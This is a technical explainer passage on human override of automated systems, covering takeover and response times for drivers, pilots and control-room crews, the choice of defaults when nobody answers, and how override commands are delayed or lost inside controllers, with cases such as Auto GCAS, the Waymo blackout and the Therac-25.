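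How much time drivers need after their first input is less certain. In a review, Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that various studies recommend with the takeover times those studies measured. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds to steer or brake out of danger. The studies used different criteria for a good result, so the 6 seconds is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the time before the first input is less than a third of the total a driver needs.

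People who take over quickly can still do it badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under heavy mental workload or with short time budgets responded quickly but braked or steered violently. Liang and colleagues gave 57 drivers in a simulator 7 seconds to avoid a collision ahead. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Before each takeover request, they were also doing a memory task of varying difficulty. After a harder task, they again came closer to a collision, but their braking and steering did not differ significantly. A system that monitored only the controls might therefore have classified these takeovers as normal. Liang and colleagues found the best results when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input, and propose adding such a buffer to a predicted takeover time to set an adaptive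 time budget.

None of these experiments measures how long people take to decide whether the controller is wrong. A driver who receives a takeover request already knows that they need to take over, but someone with a veto first has to judge whether the announced action is a mistake, which may take longer than reaching for the wheel.

### Pilots and collision advisories

Airline pilots train for emergencies and know the correct response to many alerts, but they often miss short deadlines too. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, gives them 5 seconds to begin a climb, a descent or a level-off. Boeing also made an assumption about how quickly pilots would react when it designed the 737 MAX.

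*Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) reports on 16 airline crews in simulated Boeing 727 flights, 12 with TCAS and four without. The crews with TCAS responded effectively within the time the system assumes, but not always precisely. At the peak, TCAS crews without a display of nearby traffic exceeded the commanded vertical speed by an average of 2,272 feet per minute, although a standard climb advisory requires only 1,500. Those with a traffic display exceeded it by about 1,200 to 1,300. The differences were brief and did not significantly affect how far the aircraft strayed in altitude.

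Radar data from real flights show much poorer compliance. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) examined responses to climb advisories around Boston over eight months. Only 13 percent of pilots began to respond within 5 seconds and reached the required climb rate. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but less promptly or less strongly than the system assumes, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they could safely ignore the advisory.

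A larger European study, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), had similar results. It analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings. After 8 seconds, pilots had correctly followed 38 percent of those that could be assessed. This test was too strict, because a pilot in level flight who reacts after exactly 5 seconds takes 8.1 seconds in total to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. Allowing for reaction time and acceleration raised the figure to 55 percent.

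Slowness explains only some of the failures. By the stricter test, compliance with level-off advisories improved markedly between 8 and 12 seconds, which suggests that many of those pilots were simply late. Compliance with climb advisories did not improve. More time would have helped few of the 35 pilots who, by the more generous test, had made no measurable response to a climb advisory after 8 seconds. At 12 seconds, 20 of them still had not, two were moving the wrong way, and the other 13 advisories had ended.

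Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the pilots' reasons. Seeing the other aircraft is a less convincing explanation at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster. Yet above about 29,000 feet, pilots had correctly followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories after 8 seconds by the stricter test. The radar updated each aircraft's position only every 4 seconds, so it could not time a response exactly, but timing errors are too small to explain the gap between these results and the simulator's. Crews in the simulator had trained on the advisory system the day before and knew that researchers were watching them.

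### Control-room crews

Control room operators can take far longer to diagnose a problem than to operate the controls. The International HRA Empirical Study, which tested methods of predicting operator error, timed 14 crews of nuclear operators in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Each crew had to find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. In the simpler version, the crews took about 10 to 21 minutes, and all but one met the study's 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a second fault hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak. The crews took about 20 to 45 minutes, and half missed a longer limit of 25 minutes.

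The operators were qualified, had written procedures and worked in teams, yet the slowest crew in each version took more than twice as long as the fastest. A designer who timed only the simpler version would have set a window that nearly every crew missed in the harder one. The Salem plant's crew tests had the same weakness because they left out the hardest case.

### Why people respond late

Automation can slow people down. When an automated system does a task well for long periods, the person supervising it may lose track of what is happening and need time to catch up before making a decision. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system helped make the decisions and then failed. People who had only monitored the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after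 the failure than people who had done the task themselves. Those who had kept part of the decision-making lost less understanding. The cause seemed to be the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching the system solve it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in 1999 by asking students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had an aid that announced when they needed to respond but occasionally missed an event. These students caught about 59 percent of the events the aid missed, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed it, although accurate gauges showed that it was wrong. This bias can delay an override until the damage is visible, because the person is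 waiting for a warning from the same system that made the mistake. In the driving experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, students who had become used to reliable braking alerts braked late when one failed to sound.

Even someone who wants to check everything may not be able to keep it up. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance. Mackworth's task was duller than most supervisory jobs, but in both, signals are rare and nothing else requires the watcher to pay attention.

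An alarm can help with lost vigilance because it draws attention back to the task. It helps less when someone is out of the loop and has to work out what the alarm means. It doesn't help with automation bias when the controller detects no problem and so sounds no alarm.

### Limits of the measurements

Nearly all the driving experiments took place in simulators. Only 5 of the 129 in the meta-analysis used a real car. A crash in a simulator can't hurt anyone, so participants may feel less need to hurry and may take longer than they would on a road.

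Other features of the experiments probably make people faster. Participants usually know that an alarm is coming. In Liang and colleagues' simulator study, drivers practised for ten minutes and then experienced nine takeovers, each beginning within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. They had little time to become bored or drowsy, or to forget what the alert meant.

The participants are also volunteers, and many are students, especially in studies with simpler simulators. Wang and Zhou avoided the artificial setting by using recordings of everyday driving, but many came from enthusiasts who contributed their own trips and may know their systems unusually well. Some of these biases lengthen the measured times and others shorten them, so designers cannot correct a laboratory average with a standard multiplier.

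## What should the system do when nobody answers in time?

A sleeping driver will miss any deadline, so the controller needs a default action for when nobody responds in time.

When the system receives no answer, the supervisor may agree with the announced action, may still be trying to understand the alarm, or may have left the room or fainted. They may also have answered already, but a slow link or a queue is delaying the reply. The system often cannot tell these cases apart, so any default will suit only some of them.

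| Default | Works well if the silent person | Goes wrong if the silent person |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the announced action | Agrees, or needs the action and cannot respond | Would have objected but was confused or slow |
| Hold the current state and wait | Is about to answer, and waiting is cheap | Will never answer, or waiting is dangerous |
| Retreat to a safe state | Is absent or incapacitated | Was content, and the retreat creates a new hazard |
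| Hand over control regardless | Is ready to take over | Is absent, asleep or confused |

When nobody answers, the defibrillator vest and the A350's emergency descent system go ahead. Going ahead can save time when people mostly agree with the controller. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a burst steam generator tube in which the expected time to finish a series of emergency tasks was shortest at level 6, where the automation acts unless the operator objects.

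Holding is often the most cautious default, for example when an AI agent needs approval to delete files, but it can fail badly when many machines hold at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A spike in requests delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

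A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 7.5 minutes. A designer who measured response times on an ordinary day would not expect this, because the event that produces the requests also delays the answers.

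Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped taxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively, which moves the default from holding towards proceeding.

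### Takeover requests in cars

Inagaki and Sheridan criticised handing over control by default, whether or not the human has responded. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which are separate from Sheridan's ten-step scale. The conditionally automated cars in the takeover experiments are level 3. SAE's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels, keeps a rule from the 2016 edition that the system disengages "an appropriate time after issuing a request to intervene". This leaves nobody driving if the driver has not responded by then.

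In *Automated Driving*, Inagaki (2017) compared this baseline with four other designs, each based on a level of Sheridan's scale. The controller announces its own withdrawal. At level 5 it withdraws only if the driver accepts control, and at level 6 it withdraws unless the driver objects. In two of the designs, the car can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

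| Design | Message to the driver | If the driver does not respond | If the driver vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Take over within 10 seconds | The system switches off after 10 seconds and nobody drives | No veto available |
| Level 5 | Take over; the system will switch off once you have | The system keeps control and seeks a minimal risk condition | No veto available |
| Level 6 | Take over within 10 seconds, or veto | The system switches off after 10 seconds and nobody drives | The system seeks a minimal risk condition |
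| Level 6.5 | Take over at once; the system is about to switch off | The system switches off at once and nobody drives | No veto available |
| Level 7 | Take over at once; the system has just switched off | Nobody drives | No veto available |

Inagaki and Sheridan then compared the designs by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here *a* is the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, *b* is the benefit when the automation brings the car to a minimal risk condition, and *c* is the loss when nobody is in control. *T*, *V* and *N* are the probabilities that the driver takes over, vetoes or does nothing.

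*U(baseline) = aT − c(1 − T)*

*U(level 5) = aT + b(1 − T)*

*U(level 6) = aT + bV − cN, where V + N = 1 − T*

*U(level 6.5) = a′T′ − c(1 − T′)*

At level 6.5, *a′* and *T′* are smaller than *a* and *T* because the driver has almost no time. Inagaki and Sheridan left level 7 out of the calculation because it gives no notice before the system switches off. They assumed that drivers are equally likely to take over in the first three designs, since the warning is the same. Subtracting one line from another then gives the ranking:

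*U(level 5) − U(level 6) = (b + c)N*

*U(level 6) − U(baseline) = (b + c)V*

Level 5 is best, followed by level 6, the baseline and level 6.5. Inagaki and Sheridan call the difference between level 6 and the baseline the value of veto power. It arises because drivers who know they cannot cope can tell the car so at level 6, whereas in the baseline they can only let the time run out.

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 4 and *c* is 100, which are invented values, and that 95 percent of drivers take over, 3 percent would veto and 2 percent do nothing. Level 5 then scores 9.7, level 6 scores 7.6 and the baseline scores 4.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the few cases in which nobody drives.

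Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the definition of conditional automation (SAE level 3) was incomplete. In the best design, the car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond, but level 3 made the driver responsible for stopping it. Level 4 did not fit either, because a level 4 car must not depend on the driver responding. They proposed either restoring a category from SAE's 2014 edition, in which the car requests help and stops itself if none comes, or rewriting level 3 to work the same way.

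### How well the ranking holds up

The assumption of equal takeover rates is doubtful. A driver who knows that the car will stop itself has less reason to hurry, and drivers do take longer when they have more time. But the effect would have to be enormous to change the result. In the invented example, the share of drivers who take over at level 5 would have to fall from 95 percent to about 8 percent before level 5 did as badly as the baseline.

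The value of the automated stop matters more. A takeover request often means that the automation has reached its limits or that something has broken, which is a poor time to rely on it. The ranking still holds if the stop does harm, as long as a car with nobody in control would do more, which keeps *b + c* above zero. If a power failure disables the automation completely, level 5 offers no advantage.

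Level 6 does worse than level 5 only because this version of it switches off when the driver doesn't respond. A car could instead stop itself whether the driver vetoes or doesn't respond. That should do better than level 5, because a driver who cannot cope could make the car begin stopping immediately by vetoing. Inagaki questions whether it is safe for a car to go 10 seconds without effective control before it begins to stop.

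SAE's document partly answers the criticism. It imposes no requirements on a car's design, and a level 3 car may stop in its lane if the user doesn't respond. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a vehicle function separate from the automation level. Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, agrees that a car that does only the minimum for level 3 is unlikely to be safe. But he argues that a car that can always bring itself to a minimal risk condition is level 4 by definition. The 2021 edition of SAE's document supports him, since one of its level 4 examples is a motorway system that alerts the user to resume driving and stops safely if the user is asleep. A car that can stop safely only where there is a free shoulder is still level 3.

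The missing design therefore fits the current scheme if it guarantees a safe stop. Inagaki and Sheridan's practical objection still holds, because a buyer cannot tell from the label "level 3" what the car will do if the driver does not respond.

The answer also depends on what counts as a safe stop. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), points out that if any stop counts, every car that can brake to a halt is level 4 and level 3 disappears. As a minimum standard, he proposes that the car should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or a fault in the vehicle other than its automation, prevents it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets the standard. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but the automation has still failed.

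A car stopped in a live lane can be deadly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was because a driver failed to respond. Koopman suggests limiting level 3 to conditions where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, such as slow traffic jams.

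Carmakers disagree about whether level 3 is worth pursuing. Mercedes and BMW have given it up for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Volkswagen has begun testing it in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for its pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high g-forces, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), such crashes caused a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years. Extra training did not help, and warnings did not solve the problem.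 Warnings had to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Unconscious or overloaded pilots missed them altogether.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin developed a system that recovers the aircraft automatically. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

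1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began now. The escape is a roll until the wings are level, followed by a 5 g pull-up.
3. It scans the map ahead in a fan shape. In a turn the fan extends into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
4. It divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
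5. It lays the predicted escape path over that side view. If the two touch anywhere, the flight controls carry out the escape.

The system checks whether the escape path, rather than the aircraft's current path, would clear the ground. A pilot can dive straight at a hillside without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull up.

A rough calculation shows how much lower this lets the pilot fly. At constant speed and with the wings already level, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is:

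*Height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln((n − cos θ) ÷ (n − 1))*

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *n* is the strength of the pull-up in g, and *θ* is the angle of the dive. At 200 metres per second and 30 degrees, a 5 g pull-up takes about 130 metres of height. The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so a warning that gave the pilot 5 seconds to react would have to sound 500 metres higher. It would sound constantly during low flying among hills. A gentler 2 g pull-up would take about 510 metres and have to start nearly 4 seconds earlier than the 5 g one.

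LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied a version for small civil aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They also link strong pull-ups to fewer unwanted activations, but their flight tests suggest that a gentler system can work too if it has several escape routes to choose from.

Waiting also makes a pilot's lack of response easier to interpret. A pilot who hasn't pulled up ten seconds before impact may be lining up a target. But very few pilots who knew where they were would still be heading for the ground at the last moment when a 5 g pull-up could avoid it, so inaction at that point is strong evidence that something is wrong.

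The pilot can keep the system from acting by pulling up first. In an early version that Inagaki places at level 6, the computer gives a warning and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. The later design, as Griffin and colleagues describe it, acts once the pilot can no longer avoid the crash, which leaves almost no veto window. After the recovery has started, an F-16 pilot can interrupt it by holding a paddle switch on the control stick. Moving the stick may not be enough, because the system sometimes has to cancel the inputs of a pilot who is disoriented and steering towards the ground, or unconscious and leaning on the stick. An incapacitated person is unlikely to operate a separate switch by accident, and the same is true of the vest's two buttons. LeClair and colleagues also want a disconnect in the civil version, so that the pilot can take manual control immediately.

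Three requirements govern the design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system stays inactive. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of an aircraft whose sensors may be wrong about which way up it is. The system stays inactive because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. It will therefore let some crashes happen that a system that intervened more readily might have prevented. The argument for this ordering is that pilots often ignore or disable safety systems that interfere too much, and so lose their protection.

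The system has saved a number of pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The totals probably differ mainly because they date from different times. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but that figure describes its capability, not a measured fall in deaths.

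None of these tallies includes nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but the manoeuvre is unnecessary. LeClair and colleagues expect some in military flying. Their trial of an experimental civil system had few, but the testers also found critical deficiencies in the software. The trial covered 53 flights and about 61 hours, which is too little to measure rare errors. The benefits of acting when a pilot does not respond are therefore better documented than the harms.

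### Vigilance devices in trains

Railways check that the driver can respond even when there is no emergency. A vigilance device gives a signal at intervals, often about once a minute if the driver has not touched the controls, and the driver must press a pedal or button. If the driver does nothing, the device gives a louder warning and, a few seconds later, applies the brakes.

This default suits railways because a stopped train is usually safe. It stays on its track, and signals hold back the train behind. An unnecessary stop may delay the train by only a few minutes, so the device can treat any lack of response as incapacity. Auto GCAS has to wait for much stronger evidence because an unnecessary pull-up can ruin a mission or endanger the aircraft. SAE notes that some cars with driver assistance, like trains, may brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising.

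Pressing a pedal shows that a train driver is awake but not that they are watching the line, and with practice the pressing can become automatic. Stopping the train is also not always safe. A train on fire should not stop in a tunnel if it can reach the open air, so some trains let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train has left the tunnel.

### Choosing a default

The choice between acting and not acting depends on how harmful each mistake would be and how likely it is that the action is needed. Let *p* be the probability that the action is needed, given that nobody has answered. Acting causes less expected harm than doing nothing if:

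*p > harm of wrong action ÷ (harm of wrong action + harm of wrong inaction)*

Suppose that 5 percent of a defibrillator vest's alarms are real, and that patients fail to respond to 98 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones. Then 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.095), or about 34 percent, of unanswered alarms are real. If withholding a needed shock is 100 times as bad as giving a mistaken one, the vest should deliver the shock whenever the probability that the alarm is real is above about 1 percent. The vest should therefore deliver the shock by default when the patient doesn't respond, even though about two-thirds of unanswered alarms are false.

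By the same rule, a program that is about to delete a company's old records should instead wait. If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, *p* has to exceed 99 percent before the program deletes anything. Silence barely changes *p*, because the manager is as likely to be at lunch when the deletion is wrong as when it is right.

When there are more than two options, the designer can compare the expected harm of each, including the harm if many machines do the same thing at once. For example, stopping is a nuisance when one taxi does it, but it can block a city's fire engines when several hundred do.

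Sometimes every option is dangerous, and the least harmful one can change within seconds. If an engine fails early in a takeoff, the pilot should stop. Above the takeoff decision speed, the standard rule is to take off and make an emergency landing. Pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the failure, decide and begin to stop. Inagaki modelled this choice, allowing for false alerts and hesitant pilots. He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the decision speed, but the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would help the pilot decide, but in experiments better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between pilot and computer.

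A controller can also choose the best available option from a ranked list of fallbacks. For a car, Stanford CIS lists stopping places that range from the lane itself, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or a hospital's emergency entrance.

The system can also give the person more time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan considered a car that does this by braking gently as it issues the takeover request, which also makes any crash less severe. If braking also makes drivers more likely to take over, it improves the baseline and level 6 designs in their model. At level 5 it helps only if the driver is more dependable than the automation in an emergency, because otherwise it encourages the less dependable of the two to take control.

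Designers can avoid some of these situations by having the system request a takeover while a safe fallback still exists. For example, a car that may need help in a long tunnel with no hard shoulder can make the request before it enters, and pull over there if nobody answers.

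## What happens inside a controller when an override arrives late?

After a person presses the override button, the command passes through several stages before it reaches the brake. A delay at any stage can make the command arrive after the cutoff, even if the person pressed the button in time.

### From button to brake

In this invented example, a warehouse crane moves pallets by itself while a supervisor watches from another building and can stop it with a button on a console. The times below are also invented and are in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second.

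| Stage | What happens | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The console reads the button every 20 ms and waits for two readings that agree | 20 | 40 |
| Transmission | The message crosses the network, sometimes after a failed first attempt | 5 | 60 |
| Queueing and validation | The message waits for the crane's processor, which then checks it for 3 ms | 3 | 75 |
| Arbitration | The motion program weighs the override against other commands at the start of its next cycle | 0 | 10 |
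| Actuation | The brake closes | 100 | 150 |
| Total | | 128 | 335 |

The console needs two readings because metal contacts bounce when they close, which can look like several presses. This requirement can make the console miss a very short tap. Emergency stop buttons avoid this problem by locking in when someone presses them, as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) requires.

Validation checks that the message is intact, that the sender has authority to stop the crane, and that the message refers to the current action. These checks keep out intruders and mistakes, but they can cause delays. If the crane had to look up the supervisor's permissions on a distant server, a slow server could make the override fail. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring fewer checks for a stop than for a start.

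Arbitration settles conflicts between commands. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a motor maker's guide, explains that stop functions must take priority over related start functions. An emergency stop also overrides all other machine operations, but ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) forbids it to impair protective functions such as fire suppression. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) considers vehicles that can override their operators once the risk becomes grave, like the F-16s with Auto GCAS.

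In the crane, up to 185 ms can pass before the motion program processes the override, not counting the time the brake takes. If the countdown on the supervisor's screen reaches zero at the cutoff, someone who presses in the last 185 ms may be too late. The countdown should therefore end at least 185 ms before the cutoff, which is a small correction for a person who needs several seconds to respond.

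### Waiting for the processor

Much of the crane's variable delay comes from queueing. Its processor runs several programs in turn, each with a fixed priority, and a higher-priority program can interrupt a lower-priority one. Engineers can plan for most of these programs because they run at regular intervals, but an override can come at any moment.

| Program, from highest to lowest priority | Runs every | Takes |
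|---|---|---|
| Motion control | 10 ms | 4 ms |
| Sensor reading | 20 ms | 5 ms |
| Screen update | 100 ms | 20 ms |
| Override handler | When an override arrives | 3 ms |

These regular programs take up 85 percent of the processor's time. An override that arrives at a quiet moment takes 3 ms to handle. Engineers have to plan for the worst-case response time, which is the longest an override can take when everything else needs the processor at once. Mathai Joseph and Paritosh Pandya published an equation for it in 1986, and later researchers added a term for blocking:

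*R = C + B + Σ ⌈R ÷ Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ*

*R* is the response time, *C* is the handler's running time, and *B* is the time it may have to wait for a lower-priority program. The sum covers every higher-priority program, where *Tⱼ* is the interval between runs and *Cⱼ* is the time each run takes. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of runs. Because *R* appears on both sides, engineers start with a guess, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until it stops changing.

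Running each program once takes 3 + 4 + 5 + 20 = 32 ms. But motion control starts four times in 32 ms and sensor reading starts twice, which raises the total to 49 ms. Repeating the calculation with each new total gives 58, 62, 71 and then 75 ms, after which the total stops changing. The override can therefore take 75 ms, although its handler needs only 3 ms.

Giving the handler the highest priority can fail to prevent the delay if programs share data. Suppose the handler checks the supervisor's authority against a list of logged-in staff, which the screen program locks for up to 2 ms while updating it. If an override arrives just after the list is locked, the handler has to wait. Meanwhile, motion control and sensor reading can interrupt the screen program, which has a lower priority than either. The list can then stay locked for up to 15 ms, in which case the override takes 18 ms.

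This problem is called priority inversion, because less urgent programs hold up the most urgent one. If a medium-priority camera program needs the processor for 200 ms at that moment, the override can take 582 ms. The usual remedy is priority inheritance, in which a program that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the program waiting for it. The screen program then finishes its 2 ms of work without interruption, and the override takes at most 5 ms.

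NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander had this problem in 1997. A weather program held a lock that a more urgent program needed, while other work kept interrupting the weather program. The computer reset itself repeatedly until engineers on Earth switched on priority inheritance.

A high-priority override also delays every lower-priority task. In the crane, the override takes 5 ms and motion control takes 4 ms, so both still fit within the 10 ms cycle. If a faulty button sent two overrides in one cycle, the total would be 14 ms, and the crane would correct its movement late. The controller can prevent this by briefly ignoring repeats of the same command.

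### The race with the commit command

An override that arrives before the commit point can still fail if the controller checks for overrides and issues its command in two separate steps. Suppose the crane's controller checks for an override before releasing a pallet, finds none, and takes 5 ms to prepare the release command. If an override arrives during those 5 ms, the controller may record it and show "cancelled" on the supervisor's screen, then release the pallet anyway.

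A supervisor may try to stop a controller from releasing a pallet just as the deadline arrives. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on whether the controller processes the override or the release first. They can handle it by keeping a single record of the action's state, which starts as "pending" and can change only once, to either "committed" or "cancelled". The processor checks and changes the record in one indivisible step. If the override comes first, the attempt to commit fails and the pallet is not released. If the commit comes first, the attempt to cancel fails, and the controller can report to the supervisor that the release has begun.

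The supervisor needs that answer to know what to do next. Similarly, in European train control, the driver's display always shows when the train's permission to proceed becomes shorter, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Degraded situations (DEG)*.

A single record works only if every command must pass through it. If the override goes to one computer after another has already sent the release command to the hook, the first computer may cancel an action already under way. The final check therefore belongs as close to the hook as possible.

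### How the Therac-25 lost a correction

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, which passed through equipment that turned it into X-rays and spread them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready, so she switched it on. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened in the software.

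1. When the operator first entered the mode, the software loaded the settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. During this time, the software ran a delay routine several times. The routine looked for edits only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off at the end of its first run.
3. The operator made her correction and returned to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds. By then the routine had stopped looking for edits, so the software kept the beam settings for X-rays.
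4. Another program, which controlled the turntable, read the new mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. No part of the software checked whether the turntable and the beam settings matched.

The machine had therefore carried out half of the correction. The doctors had prescribed a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also received an overdose and died three weeks later.

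The operator had corrected the mode before she switched on the beam, so nothing physical prevented the machine from using the right settings. The software had a cutoff that nobody had chosen and that the screen did not show. It affected skilled operators most, because they typed fast enough to finish an edit while the magnets were moving. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator reproduced the fault and found that it depended on typing speed. An engineer from the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edit had to be fast.

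AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This prevented the dangerous late edits, but an operator who made a mistake then had to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again. Leveson and Turner report that FDA objected because the letter did not explain the danger. AECL later changed the software to check for edits until all the magnets were set and to detect when the operator was still editing.

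An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but the error did not cause overdoses because separate electrical circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine made unusual edits and repeatedly blew its fuses. Leveson and Turner conclude that the specific error mattered less than the decision to rely on software alone for safety.

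### Time of issue or time of receipt

A controller also needs a rule to decide which overrides are late. The rule can use either the time the person issued the command or the time the controller received it.

Suppose the crane's cutoff is noon. The console sends an override 0.10 seconds before noon, and the message takes 0.14 seconds to arrive. The command therefore arrives 0.04 seconds after the cutoff, which makes it late if the controller uses the time of receipt but on time if it uses the time of issue.

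Judging an override by its time of receipt is simpler, because only the controller's clock matters, but it gives supervisors on slow links less time than those on fast ones. Judging it by its time of issue treats them equally but depends on the console's clock being right. Suppose the deadline is noon. If the console's clock is 0.2 seconds fast, it marks an override sent 0.1 seconds before noon as 0.1 seconds late, and the controller wrongly refuses it. If the clock is 0.2 seconds slow, an override sent 0.15 seconds after noon appears to be on time. Someone who can change the clock can also backdate a command.

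When noon comes, the controller cannot know whether a timely override is still on its way. If it wants to count every override by its time of issue, it has to wait before it acts:

*Commit point ≥ cutoff + longest delay after sending + largest clock error*

In the crane, the delay after sending is at most 145 ms. With a clock error of up to 200 ms, the controller has to wait at least 345 ms after the cutoff. If it cannot wait that long, an override that counts as on time may arrive after the action has begun, when the controller can no longer simply cancel it.

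Under both rules, the controller can also wrongly accept stale commands, which arrive after the situation has changed. Suppose the supervisor tries to stop pallet 14 while the network is down, and the message arrives 40 seconds later, when the crane is moving pallet 15. The supervisor issued the message and the controller received it before the cutoff for pallet 15, so the controller accepts it under either rule and the crane stops the wrong move.

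The controller can avoid applying a late override to the wrong action by giving each announced action its own number and accepting only overrides that include that number. This works even if the operator's and controller's clocks disagree. An emergency stop should not need a number, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a missed one. An old command to resume is more dangerous. With a crane, for example, someone may have walked underneath since the command was sent.

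Railways can also judge whether a stop command is late by the train's position rather than by when the signaller sent the command. *Definition of Emergency Stop Area for railML 3.3* (Jost, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of stop for a danger area. A conditional stop applies only if the front of the train has not yet reached the area, while an unconditional stop applies wherever the train is.

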